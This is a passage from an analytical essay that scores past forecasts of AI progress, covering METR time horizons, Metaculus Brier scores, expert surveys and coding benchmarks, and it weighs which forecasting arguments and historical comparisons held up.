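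The panel came closer on METR's time horizons, but mainly because it was forecasting only about eight months ahead. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts, made from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, when the longest at the survey's opening was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The panel's year-end forecast had nearly come true in less than three weeks, partly because METR was only now publishing a figure for a model that Anthropic had announced in April.

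GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is probably about a working day, on the rough estimate given earlier. If that's right, AI reached an eight-hour horizon around the end of 2026, and all three groups were too skeptical. Their median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. These forecasts were made after 2025, so they don't count in the record of claims, but they are the best direct comparison of the three groups on a coding measure.

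On time horizons, the superforecasters were a little closer than the experts, whereas in 2022 the experts were closer. The institute says the two groups usually agree, and that when they don't, experts tend to expect more progress. Todd says superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, and AI experts did better. This fits the 2022 mathematics and language questions but not the time horizons, so which group came closer depends on the question.

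### Open crowds

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and it publishes two combined forecasts for each question. The community prediction is a kind of median that takes account of when people forecast. The Metaculus prediction gives more weight to users with good records and then pushes the result away from the middle to offset common biases. Metaculus scored both on AI questions:

| | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 questions about a number or date (ranked probability score) |
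|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge (50%, or an even spread) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The ranked probability score is the Brier score applied to a whole distribution. It is calculated by taking the squared error of the probability the forecaster gave to a result below each possible threshold, then averaging over all thresholds.

A score of 0.207 looks close to 0.25, and a critic working from a smaller set of questions had called the crowd's performance "near chance". Metaculus answered with some arithmetic about how low a good forecaster can expect to score. Suppose an event really has probability p and the forecaster says p. It happens with probability p and costs (1 − p)², and otherwise it costs p², so the expected penalty is

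p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A forecast that gives the true probability has an expected Brier score of 0.25 at 50% and about 0.21 at 29%. Metaculus simulated its 64 questions assuming every community forecast gave the true probability, and nearly a quarter of the simulations scored worse than the community's actual 0.207. So the community's forecasts were informative, and the data are consistent with them being well calibrated.

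The 152 questions also cover AI laws, export bans, funding and the popularity of research fields, so these numbers don't measure how well Metaculus forecasts AI coding. Metaculus staff wrote the analysis. The crowd's two coding forecasts discussed earlier, on contest problems and the APPS benchmark, were too low.

A paid tournament on the same site used 111 questions on AI progress that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Open Philanthropy (2023) found no overall bias in the forecasts, but only because the crowd's underestimates of benchmark progress cancelled out its overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

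The analysis includes a warning against reading too much into this. The computing questions were partly about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, or very soon after.

The tournament also provides weak evidence about who forecasts well. Its average log score on numerical questions was 0.70, where a forecast that spreads probability evenly scores 0 and higher is better. In an earlier round, a smaller group of leading Metaculus users and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions. The gap may mean that the selected group forecast much better than the open crowd, but the two groups answered different questions, and the later ones may have been harder. Within the tournament, forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, probably because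 every question had at least 25.

### AI researchers in 2016

Machine learning researchers have the longest forecasting record. In 2016 AI Impacts asked them when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing Python. Each person gave the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the median answers against what AI could do by February 2023. The researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and he counted ten.

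He gave them a Brier score of 0.19. After readers disputed some of his judgements, he changed two of them in the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post, which raised the score to 0.21. The entire increase came from deciding that AI could, after all, explain its own moves in a computer game. The other change, about the video game StarCraft, didn't affect the score because the researchers had given that task a 50% chance, so the penalty was 0.25 either way. With 32 tasks, one debatable judgement can move the average by 0.025.

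Counting the tasks in the corrected version shows what the score is made of:

| Chance implied by the survey | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

This is respectable calibration for a survey six and a half years old. But someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be done, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored about 0.21. So the survey predicted the number of completed tasks well but was less good at predicting which ones. It did have some skill at picking them, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the forecasts randomly between tasks.

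The researchers were too skeptical about code in particular. They gave AI a 10% chance of writing good Python within three years and a 50% chance within ten, and Levermore counted the task as done after about six and a half. His scoring method understated their forecast, because it rounded down to the last stated probability, 10%, while a straight line between the two points gives about 24%. Across all the tasks, he thought AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in coding and text, and slower in robotics and games.

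Scott Alexander independently scored the same survey and reached a similar result. He suspected that the researchers had been lucky, given how poorly the 2022 panel had done. Levermore's test gives some idea of how much luck could have affected the score. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything 1.5 times later, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Their timing was close to the best-scoring one, but a small number of tasks determined which timing scored best.

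The researchers' 0.21 and Metaculus's 0.207 are not directly comparable because the questions, dates and difficulty were all different.

### People who choose what to predict

The State of AI Report's 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses can't yield a Brier score, because its forecasters don't give probabilities.

The State of AI Report's forecasting record varies more by subject than by year. In the 2018 to 2024 editions, forecasts about companies and their products scored 75%, counting partial hits as half, and research forecasts scored 63%. Hardware forecasts scored 44%, and investment and geopolitics forecasts each scored 38%. The categories are small, with only four forecasts each for investment and geopolitics. According to the State of AI Report (2026), timing was the most common fault. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would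 become part of the US-China trade war. It counted that as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

The State of AI Report's latest grades show how much a score depends on the grader. The 2025 edition predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model, took first place on a leaderboard for building websites. The State of AI Report counted this as a hit but acknowledged that the lead was on one type of task. The result fits the prediction's wording, but someone who read the prediction as a claim about general leadership would call it partly right. The 2025 forecasts scored 45% overall, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

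Taylor's convenience sample includes 12 graded predictions about 2025:

| Her verdict, in this report's terms | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too bullish | 9 | A single model will score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard knowledge test. The best score was 37.2% |
| Right | 1 | Marcus's claim that no system would do more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage |
| Partly right | 1 | Most developers will stop using Adam, a standard training method. A rival became popular |
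| Too skeptical | 1 | Taylor's own guess that word puzzles easy for people would still defeat AI |

Taylor's list suggests that people overestimated AI in 2025, while Todd, who covered a period that includes most of that year, concluded that almost everyone underestimated it. Both can be right because they used different kinds of forecast. Todd mostly used the medians of panels, in which extreme answers cancel out. Taylor collected individual posts, including a prediction that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Her list also contains several claims about effects on the world, which have lagged behind benchmark scores throughout.

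The two kinds of forecaster differed widely on mathematics. In 2024 the AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions, during 2025. None did, so his Brier penalty is 0.36. In December of that year more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of that kind. According to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026, which makes McLau about nine months early and the researchers about 28 years late. McLau's forecast is labelled "too bullish" because its deadline passed, but it would have been much more useful for planning than the researchers' forecast.

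One correct prediction doesn't show that a forecaster is reliable, though. Marcus made the only fully correct prediction in Taylor's list, and he was also right that agents would be unreliable. But in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted world-class AI mathematicians within a year, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

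### Where the questions overlap

Only a few questions allow a direct ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, the AI Digest median was 7 points too high for the end of 2025. *AI 2027* was 10.5 points too high for the middle of the year, even though it came out months later, when a record of 72% had already been published. *AI 2027* was a story with a specific date for each event, while the AI Digest forecast was the median of 378 answers to a single question, which is probably a safer way to forecast.

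On FrontierMath, the AI Digest crowd of amateurs and junior professionals forecast more accurately than LEAP's much more distinguished panel. The crowd's median forecast for the end of 2025, from a survey that closed in January 2025, was 40%, and the actual score was about 40%. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025 and so had at least seven months' more information, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and most other members forecast even lower scores. The actual score had reached 94% by September 2026.

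Part of the difference may come from the starting figures. AI Digest told its respondents that o3 had scored 24%, which was OpenAI's own measurement, but the highest score in Epoch AI's tests of o3 was 18.7%. A panel that started from lower scores would naturally forecast lower ones. The AI Digest respondents may also have been right about 2025 because they expected fast progress in a year when progress was fast, which would be a poor reason to trust them in a slow year.

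Revenue is the only measure that nearly every group underestimated. The AI Digest crowd's forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about half of what they were earning by the end of 2025. Superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 might turn out to be too high.

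Company leaders can't be ranked because they didn't answer any of these surveys as a group. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months, which fits Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, at least at Anthropic.

| Question | Forecasts | Result | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics and language outcomes, forecast in 2022 | Average chance given: superforecasters 9.7%, domain experts 24.6% | All four happened | Domain experts |
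| All 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament | Superforecasters, domain experts, public | Mostly not about AI | Superforecasters and experts level, public far behind |
| Five benchmarks at the end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents expecting human-level AI by 2030, or later | Three medians right, two too low | No significant difference |
| SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | AI Digest 88% (December), *AI 2027* 85% (mid-year) | 80.9% and 74.5% | AI Digest |
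| FrontierMath | AI Digest 40% (end of 2025), Todd on LEAP 32% (end of 2026) | 40.7% and 94% (by September) | AI Digest |
| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, in hours | Experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3.1 by May; probably about a working day in November | Todd; the three groups too close to rank |

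## Which arguments predicted well?

Few forecasters were consistently right or consistently wrong. Marcus was right about agents and wrong about mathematics, though he reasoned in both cases from much the same view of what language models lack. Most of the other arguments that forecasters used repeatedly also predicted well on some kinds of question and badly on others.

### Extending a measured trend

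The simplest argument is that a steady growth rate will continue. METR gave coding forecasters a trend to extend in March 2025, when it reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth seemed faster from 2024, with perhaps one doubling every four months, but the evidence for this came from only a handful of models.

A horizon of h hours that doubles every D months grows in t months to

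h × 2^(t/D)

The best model in METR's original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 with a horizon of about 50 minutes. The table rounds that up to one hour and projects it forward at both rates.

| Date | Months later | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4 hours 50 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
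| February 2026 | 12 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 21 | 8 hours | 38 hours | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |

The four-month rate came much closer every time. The Opus 4.5 figure, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) quotes, is the cleanest test because METR was still using its original tasks. METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and in March it corrected a modelling mistake that had affected its results. Cotra gave the 12-hour figure two days after that correction. That figure's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes the 8 hours that the four-month rate predicts but not the 3.3 hours that the seven-month rate predicts.

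Getting the growth rate right matters more than getting the starting level right. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by about five months. The error from a wrong growth rate increases with the length of the forecast, and after 21 months the two predictions in the table differ almost fivefold.

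It was still reasonable to use the seven-month rate in 2025. It rested on six years of data and held up for most of the year. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached the predicted length only one to three months early. Opus 4.5, released the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was about seven months early.

Epoch AI attributes the faster pace to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. After they arrived, progress became two to three times as fast, mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A curve fitted to older models couldn't account for a new training method. Nguyen and Fithian found that the scale is uneven, with 30-minute tasks barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. This may explain some of the speed-up in 2024, but it can't explain why horizons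 kept doubling every four months after they passed 30 minutes.

Forecasters who tried to anticipate even faster growth did worse. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He then estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record. Starting from GPT-5, the 135-day rate gives eight hours in April 2026 and the 210-day rate gives late August. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, earlier than either rate implied.

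Schrittwieser's prediction of an eight-hour horizon by mid-2026 required only one doubling every six months from GPT-5's level, so he had left some room for error. Greenblatt's prediction of a two-week horizon around the start of 2028 will now come true if the horizon doubles once more in a little over a year, and Faisal reports that METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months.

*AI 2027* drew a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's thread noted that this curve required an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The commenter doubted that any model would come out that year with eight times GPT-5's horizon, and none did. In April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was still about 1.5 hours.

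Cotra's 2026 forecasts show how hard it is to interpret a surprising result. In January she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress had been faster. After Opus 4.6 she guessed that the figure would be more than 100 hours. In November METR reported a working week, or about 40 hours, which is at the top of her January range and well below her revised guess.

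Trend extrapolation also did well among the AI Digest respondents who explained their forecasts. The result on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning problems, was 1.13. Epoch AI found that respondents who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave no substantial reasons. Some forecasts exceeded 1.82, the highest average score the tasks appear to allow.

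### A trend that broke in February 2026

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems. The pretraining loss is the log score used earlier for forecasters, applied to the probability that the model gave the correct next word fragment at each point in a text it had not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model that always gave the correct fragment a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2.

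In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures for 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. At those rates it fell further in nine months than in the previous three years. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted about a seventh of the improvement since February.

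A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the steep rise comes from catching up and won't continue. gw offered this as the default explanation until someone finds a better one, not as established fact.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to what models can do. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding. Two broad indexes of ability, Epoch AI's and METR's, show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from METR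 researchers, who think models may differ in how well they use extra output. Extrapolation therefore worked best when forecasters applied it directly to the ability they wanted to predict. Extrapolating one of its causes, such as loss, could have made their forecasts too high or too low.

### "Models lack the ability that this task requires"

Many skeptics argued that language models lack some mental faculty and will fail at any task that depends on it until someone builds a different kind of system. In a March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus argued that making neural networks larger would not be enough, and that they need to be combined with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, doubted that AI could invent algorithms. In October 2025, Karpathy listed lasting memory among the things agents still needed.

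The argument failed on programming contests and mathematics but did better on hotel bookings and on software jobs of a few hours in 2025. The difference seems to be whether there is a reliable way to check the answer. If there is, a model can make many attempts and train on the ones that succeed, so it doesn't need the ability in the form people have it. Otherwise, the missing ability still matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

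Results on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2 are consistent with this explanation. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI found that progress on it did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, so more training on them might remove the difference.

The idea of a wall had some support, because OpenAI's pretraining loss fell slowly for more than three years. In 2025, a critic who looked only at pretraining could fairly have said that progress had nearly stalled. But coding ability kept rising because companies had found another way to improve models, and then progress in pretraining sped up too. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as evidence against a plateau.

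Marcus's best defence is that the successful systems are partly the hybrids he recommended. A coding agent runs its program in an ordinary interpreter, and a proof checker tests each step of a mathematical argument by fixed rules. Without those tools, AI would have made far more mistakes. But the tools only test the work, and the neural network wrote the proofs.

Agents may also be able to work around a lack of memory. Cotra observed in March 2026 that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but that a month-long project is much easier to divide. If agents keep detailed written records, one agent can manage the plan while others do week-long pieces, and none has to remember the whole project. She expected this to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects but probably not all, since people on a project benefit from an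 overall understanding that the records don't fully capture.

### "Benchmarks are not jobs"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both computer scientists at Princeton, are well-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2023, just after OpenAI announced GPT-4's exam results, they wrote that a professional exam is weak evidence of whether a model can do the professional's work. They gave no date by which the gap would close, so their argument can't be judged right or wrong, but it implies that models with excellent exam scores will do noticeably worse on real work.

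Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and had to gather background information and use tools as employees do (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

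Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how much useful work models can do. Benchmark makers usually compare new models with older ones rather than with people. They choose tasks that are easy to grade. And companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

In November Hong repeated the exercise with newer models, which again fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although they were about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, and an agent that can't recognise a better answer can't use extra attempts to find one.

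METR's *Notes* also include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If that applied to the 80.9% record from the end of 2025, about 40% of the attempts would be good enough to use. The figure is probably higher for supervised work, because the agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would.

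OpenAI's internal figures show weaker performance than METR's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. On METR's tasks, an equally capable model would succeed about half the time on work that takes a person a week. The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam estimated that extending METR's curve gave a task length of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI. His conversion is uncertain, and employees may also give agents jobs that nobody could finish in the expected time.

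So Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the gap, but people who took it to mean that AI would hardly improve at real work were wrong. When Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to hand over his own tasks in February, AI failed all of them, and he expected that to change by the end of the decade. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI's work on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, roughly a sixfold rise. That is still low, but the score is rising about as fast as many benchmark scores did.

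Revenue is the main evidence against a broader version of the argument, that test scores are no guide to economic value. The combined revenue of the three companies in the AI Digest survey grew by a factor of about 4.8 in 2025, and customers don't usually pay that much more for better test scores alone.

### "Scores on the steep part of the curve soon reach the top"

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. Some AI Digest respondents noticed that o3 had already scored about 72% on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that scores at that stage usually saturate quickly, and forecast close to 90% by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, two other common reasons for high forecasts were that reasoning models suited these tasks and that companies were working hard on this benchmark.

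The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic, in which ln(s / (1 − s)) rises at a steady rate, where s is the score as a fraction. This value was −0.04 for o1's 48.9% and 0.93 for o3's 71.7%, a gain of 0.97 between two models that OpenAI launched only months apart. Reaching 88% would take a further gain of about 1.06. If gains had continued at that pace, the survey's median forecast would have been cautious and *AI 2027*'s forecast of 85% by mid-2025 would have been about right. But the actual gain over all of 2025 was about 0.5.

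Two points are too few to determine a curve, and o3 was an unusually large jump. The argument also assumes a maximum score of 100%. OpenAI's later audit suggests that a model that had not seen the answers could have reached only about 84%, although Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions were holding scores back. METR gives a related reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of where growth will stop.

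Even so, the argument predicted fairly well whether scores on a test would approach the maximum, though it was poor at predicting the exact month. The survey's forecast was within the one-tenth tolerance, and Epoch's analyst thought the forecasters' reasons were broadly right and the miss shouldn't change their minds much. The same reasoning worked on other tests. FrontierMath scores rose from about 40% to 94% in nine months of 2026, and SWE-bench Pro scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

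### "This test is hard, and labs won't report their scores"

On Cybench, the hacking benchmark, many respondents' forecasts were too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents said the problems were hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others thought companies would keep a high hacking score quiet to avoid scrutiny.

METR found in a 2025 study that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Difficulty therefore helps predict which tasks models will be able to do first, but forecasters also need an estimate of how fast models are improving at hard tasks to predict when.

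The argument about reporting was plausible, because a company has reasons to hide a dangerous ability. But a high score can also support a company's case for restricting a model, as in Anthropic's later announcement of Mythos Preview, which critics called marketing. Companies have mostly withheld other information. When METR assessed AI's contribution to research at Anthropic, the company redacted material it thought could help its competitors. Forecasters who worry about secrecy should therefore ask who benefits from publishing a particular number.

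Respondents may also have overrated secrecy when they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Epoch thinks their bigger mistake was focusing on whether a model could help an expert devise a new kind of threat. Many respondents explained why that would be hard, and they were apparently right, but substantially helping a person with basic training was also enough for the higher rating. The same mistake is easy to make about hacking, where most attackers need ordinary techniques that work, not original research.

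### "Insiders see it first"

Company staff use models before the public does and have better information, so their forecasts might deserve extra weight. For example, OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but outsiders saw the figures only in November.

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code came true late, even at Anthropic. He knew better than almost anyone what the company's next models could do, but the share of code written by AI also depended on how quickly engineers changed their habits. Executives also have products to sell and investors to persuade, which can bias their forecasts, although Amodei had little to gain from a six-month deadline that he would visibly miss.

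OpenAI set itself a clearer target in autumn 2025, when it announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, says that the company had met the goal by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate. Two months later, OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so an outsider could defend either the view that OpenAI had met its goal or the view that it hadn't.

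People with inside information still have to use judgement. METR's assessors saw Anthropic's confidential evidence and reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant. An insider's forecast is most useful when it concerns a model that already exists and a test that outsiders can repeat. For 2025 and early 2026, someone with no inside information who extended METR's public four-month rate would have predicted coding ability at least as well as most executives did.

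| Date of claim | Who | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Marcus | Deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Large gains, partly with symbolic tools | Cannot be scored |
| March 2023 | Narayanan and Kapoor | Exam scores say little about professional work | None | Large gap in 2026, but narrowing | Cannot be scored |
| From March 2025 | Anyone extending METR's seven-month rate | 50% time horizon of about 3.3 hours | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Too skeptical |
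| From March 2025 | Anyone extending METR's four-month rate | 50% time horizon of about 4.8 hours | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | Right |
| Early 2025 | Greenblatt | Eight-hour horizon possible | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Cannot be scored |
| 2025 | Greenblatt | Two-week horizon | Around the start of 2028 | About one working week in November 2026 | Not yet due |
| August 2025 | Commenter on tdo's thread | No model with eight times GPT-5's 80% horizon | End of 2025 | Longest was about 1.5 hours in April 2026 | Right |
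| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own measurements | Cannot be scored |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | People still set the research priorities | Not yet due |

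## Which comparisons with the past predicted well?

Other forecasters started from a reference class, a group of earlier cases that AI seemed to resemble. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo strictly defined this method as finding out how often similar events happened in similar situations and using that frequency as the probability. He wanted people to stop using a popular name for the method, "outside view", because they also used it for many looser kinds of reasoning.

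The choice of past cases largely determines the forecast before anyone looks at the details of the new case. Suppose someone had asked in July 2021, when Codex still got most short functions wrong, how long AI would take to beat the best people at programming contests. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and its companion page on Go give the time AI took in those games, and AI Impacts (2020) summarises similar histories for the video game StarCraft and for ImageNet, an image-recognition test.

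| Comparison | Time AI took | Date implied for contests |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years from beginner to superhuman | 2070 |
| Go | More than 30 years from beginner to superhuman | After 2051 |
| StarCraft | About 20 years from beginner to high professional | 2041 |
| ImageNet | 3 years from untrained to trained human | 2024 |

AI took a little over four years to beat the best human team at the ICPC World Finals, which OpenAI's system did in September 2025. A forecaster who knew nothing about language models would have predicted a date about 45 years too late or a year too early, depending only on which past comparison they used.

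### Earlier promises to do without programmers

When Grace Hopper and others developed the first compilers, managers and colleagues feared that automatic programming would make programmers obsolete, according to Vivek Haldar. Instead, languages such as Fortran let scientists and engineers write their own programs, and demand for programmers grew rapidly. COBOL's designers hoped that code resembling English would let business analysts do without specialists. In the 1960s the economist Herbert Simon thought programming was more likely to become extinct as an occupation than to become all-powerful.

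In 1981 James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*, which promoted "fourth-generation" languages, where the user describes the result and the software works out the steps. The same year, a small British company released The Last One, a program that wrote BASIC code from menu choices. Its creator meant it to be the last program anyone would need to write. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026) concludes that the lasting results of this wave were the database language SQL, spreadsheets and report builders, which let people do more without a programmer but also created new kinds of work.

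Two articles applied this history to AI in 2025. In March, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng quoted Simon in *Learn the Language of Software* and predicted that telling people not to learn programming would look like some of the worst career advice ever given. In December, Caimito's *Why We've Tried to Replace Developers Every Decade Since 1969* listed AI last, after COBOL, diagram-to-code tools, Visual Basic and low-code products.

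Anyone who reasoned this way would have expected a useful tool, wide adoption and more programmers. Expecting only a useful tool was too modest, because none of the earlier tools could turn a description in English into a week's worth of software. Adoption was wide, as expected. Companies still employ programmers, although junior jobs have declined.

The number of programmers grows only if demand for software grows faster than each programmer's output. If AI doubles that output and customers want three times as much software, companies need 50% more programmers. If customers want only 1.5 times as much, companies need 25% fewer. Demand grew fast enough after each earlier wave of programming tools, but those tools always left new work for people, and an AI agent may be able to do that work too.

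Past failures to replace programmers are also weaker evidence than they look. If each of five tools had independently had a 45% chance of ending the occupation, there would still have been about a 5% chance that all five failed. A list of these failures also leaves out occupations that did vanish. Karpathy reminded Patel that computing was once a job people did by hand.

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a huge IBM operating system, gave a reason for the pattern in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". Some of the difficulty of programming comes from clumsy tools, and some from deciding what a program should do and how its parts fit together. If a tool completely removes a share *a* of the work, then

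speed-up = 1 / (1 − *a*)

Brooks predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. That would require removing 90% of their work, and he doubted that clumsy tools accounted for that much of it. *Software Development, Design and Coding* (Dooley, 2017) still opens its chapter on requirements with Brooks's remark that the hardest part of building software is deciding what to build.

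Stack Overflow's *The hardest part of building software is not coding, it's requirements* (2023) applied the same argument to AI. Its author once helped a team that wanted to survey people about COVID symptoms by text message. He asked what the software should do with an answer that matched none of the options. After more such questions, the team dropped the idea, and he counted that as a success.

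Brooks's formula fits the record so far. If Anthropic's engineers had spent half their time writing code, an AI that wrote all of it instantly would only double their output. METR's rough estimate that AI sped up the company's progress 1.7 to 1.8 times is close to that. But the limit applies only while people make the decisions. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes his advice that "you can't outsource your understanding", which holds as long as somebody has to know what is worth building.

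### Self-driving cars

Karpathy led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, and he told Patel that many of his intuitions about AI came from that work. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo, Google's driverless car project, took him on a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the product was very close. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had shown a truck driving itself as early as 1986.

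He explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, and each nine takes the same amount of work. His team got through two or three nines in five years. He thought software that people depend on would have to go through the same process, because one mistake can leak millions of people's personal details, but that casual projects would not.

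A Stack Overflow article also compared software more closely to driving than to chess, which has fixed rules and a clear goal. Its author thinks each additional nine of uptime costs more than the last. A website that works 99% of the time can be down for 87.6 hours a year, while one that works 99.9999% of the time can be down for only 31.5 seconds.

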